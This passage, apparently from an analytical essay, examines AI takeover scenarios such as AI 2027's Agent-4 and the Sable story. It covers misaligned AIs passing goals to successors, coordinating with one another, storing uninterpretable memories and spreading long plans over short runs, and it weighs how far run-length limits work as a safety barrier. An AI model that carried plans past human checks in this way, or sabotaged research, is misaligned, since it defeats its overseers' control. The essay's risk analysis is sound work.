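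Passing a goal on through the weights requires controlling a later model's goals, which human developers can't yet do reliably. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked why this should be any easier for an AI. Lifland agreed that if it is hard for people, it is probably hard for AIs too. But he guessed that Agent-4 does at least a thousand times as much thinking about the problem as human researchers would, and said an AI may only need to reproduce a goal that training has already produced once. Filan also noted that the goal of gaining power doesn't transfer automatically. If Agent-4 and Agent-5 each seek power for themselves, they are rivals. In the story, Agent-4 avoids this by building a successor that works for Agent-4.

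Sable is less successful. In SuperSummary's account, it can nudge its own training but at first can't redesign itself without changing its goals. It takes three years to solve that problem. So even in a story meant to show how easily an AI could win, passing goals to a much smarter successor takes longer than any run in the public record.

Karnofsky assumes that the AIs coordinate, because his essay is about whether they could win and leaves their motives for later. But copies of one model may not share a goal if their goals come from separate contexts. Lifland thought misaligned AIs from different companies would probably cooperate, but he was unsure because it would depend on how similar their goals were.

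Memory is the route with the most evidence today. Agents already use notes to continue projects through dozens of restarts, though people can read and delete those notes. In *AI 2027*, the later agents store their memories as long lists of numbers that people can't easily interpret. As far as its writers knew, no leading company was doing this in its most advanced models in 2025. *AI 2027* says that if the AIs that automate research still reason mostly in honest English, people will notice bad goals much more easily and the story will be more hopeful.

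Limiting run length is therefore a weak barrier to a plan that someone has assigned or that an agent has written down, but a stronger one to a goal that arises during a run and leaves no trace in the files or the weights. A company that relies on short runs for safety would also need to check what passes from one run to the next, because otherwise an agent may still be able to carry out a long plan over several short runs.

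Speed gives another reason to doubt that hours on a clock matter much, because a fast agent can do more in each of them. The scenarios contain extreme examples. By mid-2028 in *AI 2027*, "a century has passed" within the Agent-5 collective in six months, a rate of 200 to 1. The book credits Sable's 16-hour test with more than a trillion units of thought. As AI in Context quotes the calculation, if each unit were worth one word, a person thinking at 200 words a minute for 16 hours a day would need about 14,000 years:

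10¹² / (200 × 60 × 16 × 365) ≈ 14,000.

Most of that total comes from using 200,000 chips at once. At 100 units a second, each chip produces the equivalent of about a month of human thought in 16 hours. If the chips worked as separate agents, the test would resemble 200,000 people thinking for a month each, with no chain of reasoning longer than that. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this limit by making Sable one mind whose parts share what they learn. Today's teams of agents share much less, mostly through messages and files.

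Thinking faster also doesn't speed up everything else. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed by March 2027, but its research advances only four times as fast, because experiments take time and extra programmers add less and less. Later in the scenario, regulators still review new medicines at a pace that is "excruciatingly slow" by the AIs' standards, and a fully autonomous robot economy would need about a year to double. If a plan required 50 years of human thinking and two years of construction, an agent that thought 200 times as fast as a person would finish in two and a quarter years, and one that thought 2,000 times as fast would still need slightly more than two.

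The scenarios' timetables already assume very fast AI, so AI's speed is also not a reason to shorten them. Agent-4's copies think about 50 times as fast as people. Suppose half of the four months between its sabotage and the loss of control is thinking time and the rest is waiting for experiments and people. An agent eight times as fast as a person, roughly the best result in the timed comparisons, would need 2 × 50/8 = 12.5 months for the thinking and 2 months for the rest, or 14.5 months in all. Even if today's agents were clever enough to carry out the plan, it would take them several times as long as it takes in the story.

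Much of that waiting doesn't require a running agent. While a factory is being built or an official considers a proposal, the agent could stop completely, provided a timer restarts it and it has notes on what it was doing. A three-year plan might include no stretch of work longer than an afternoon.
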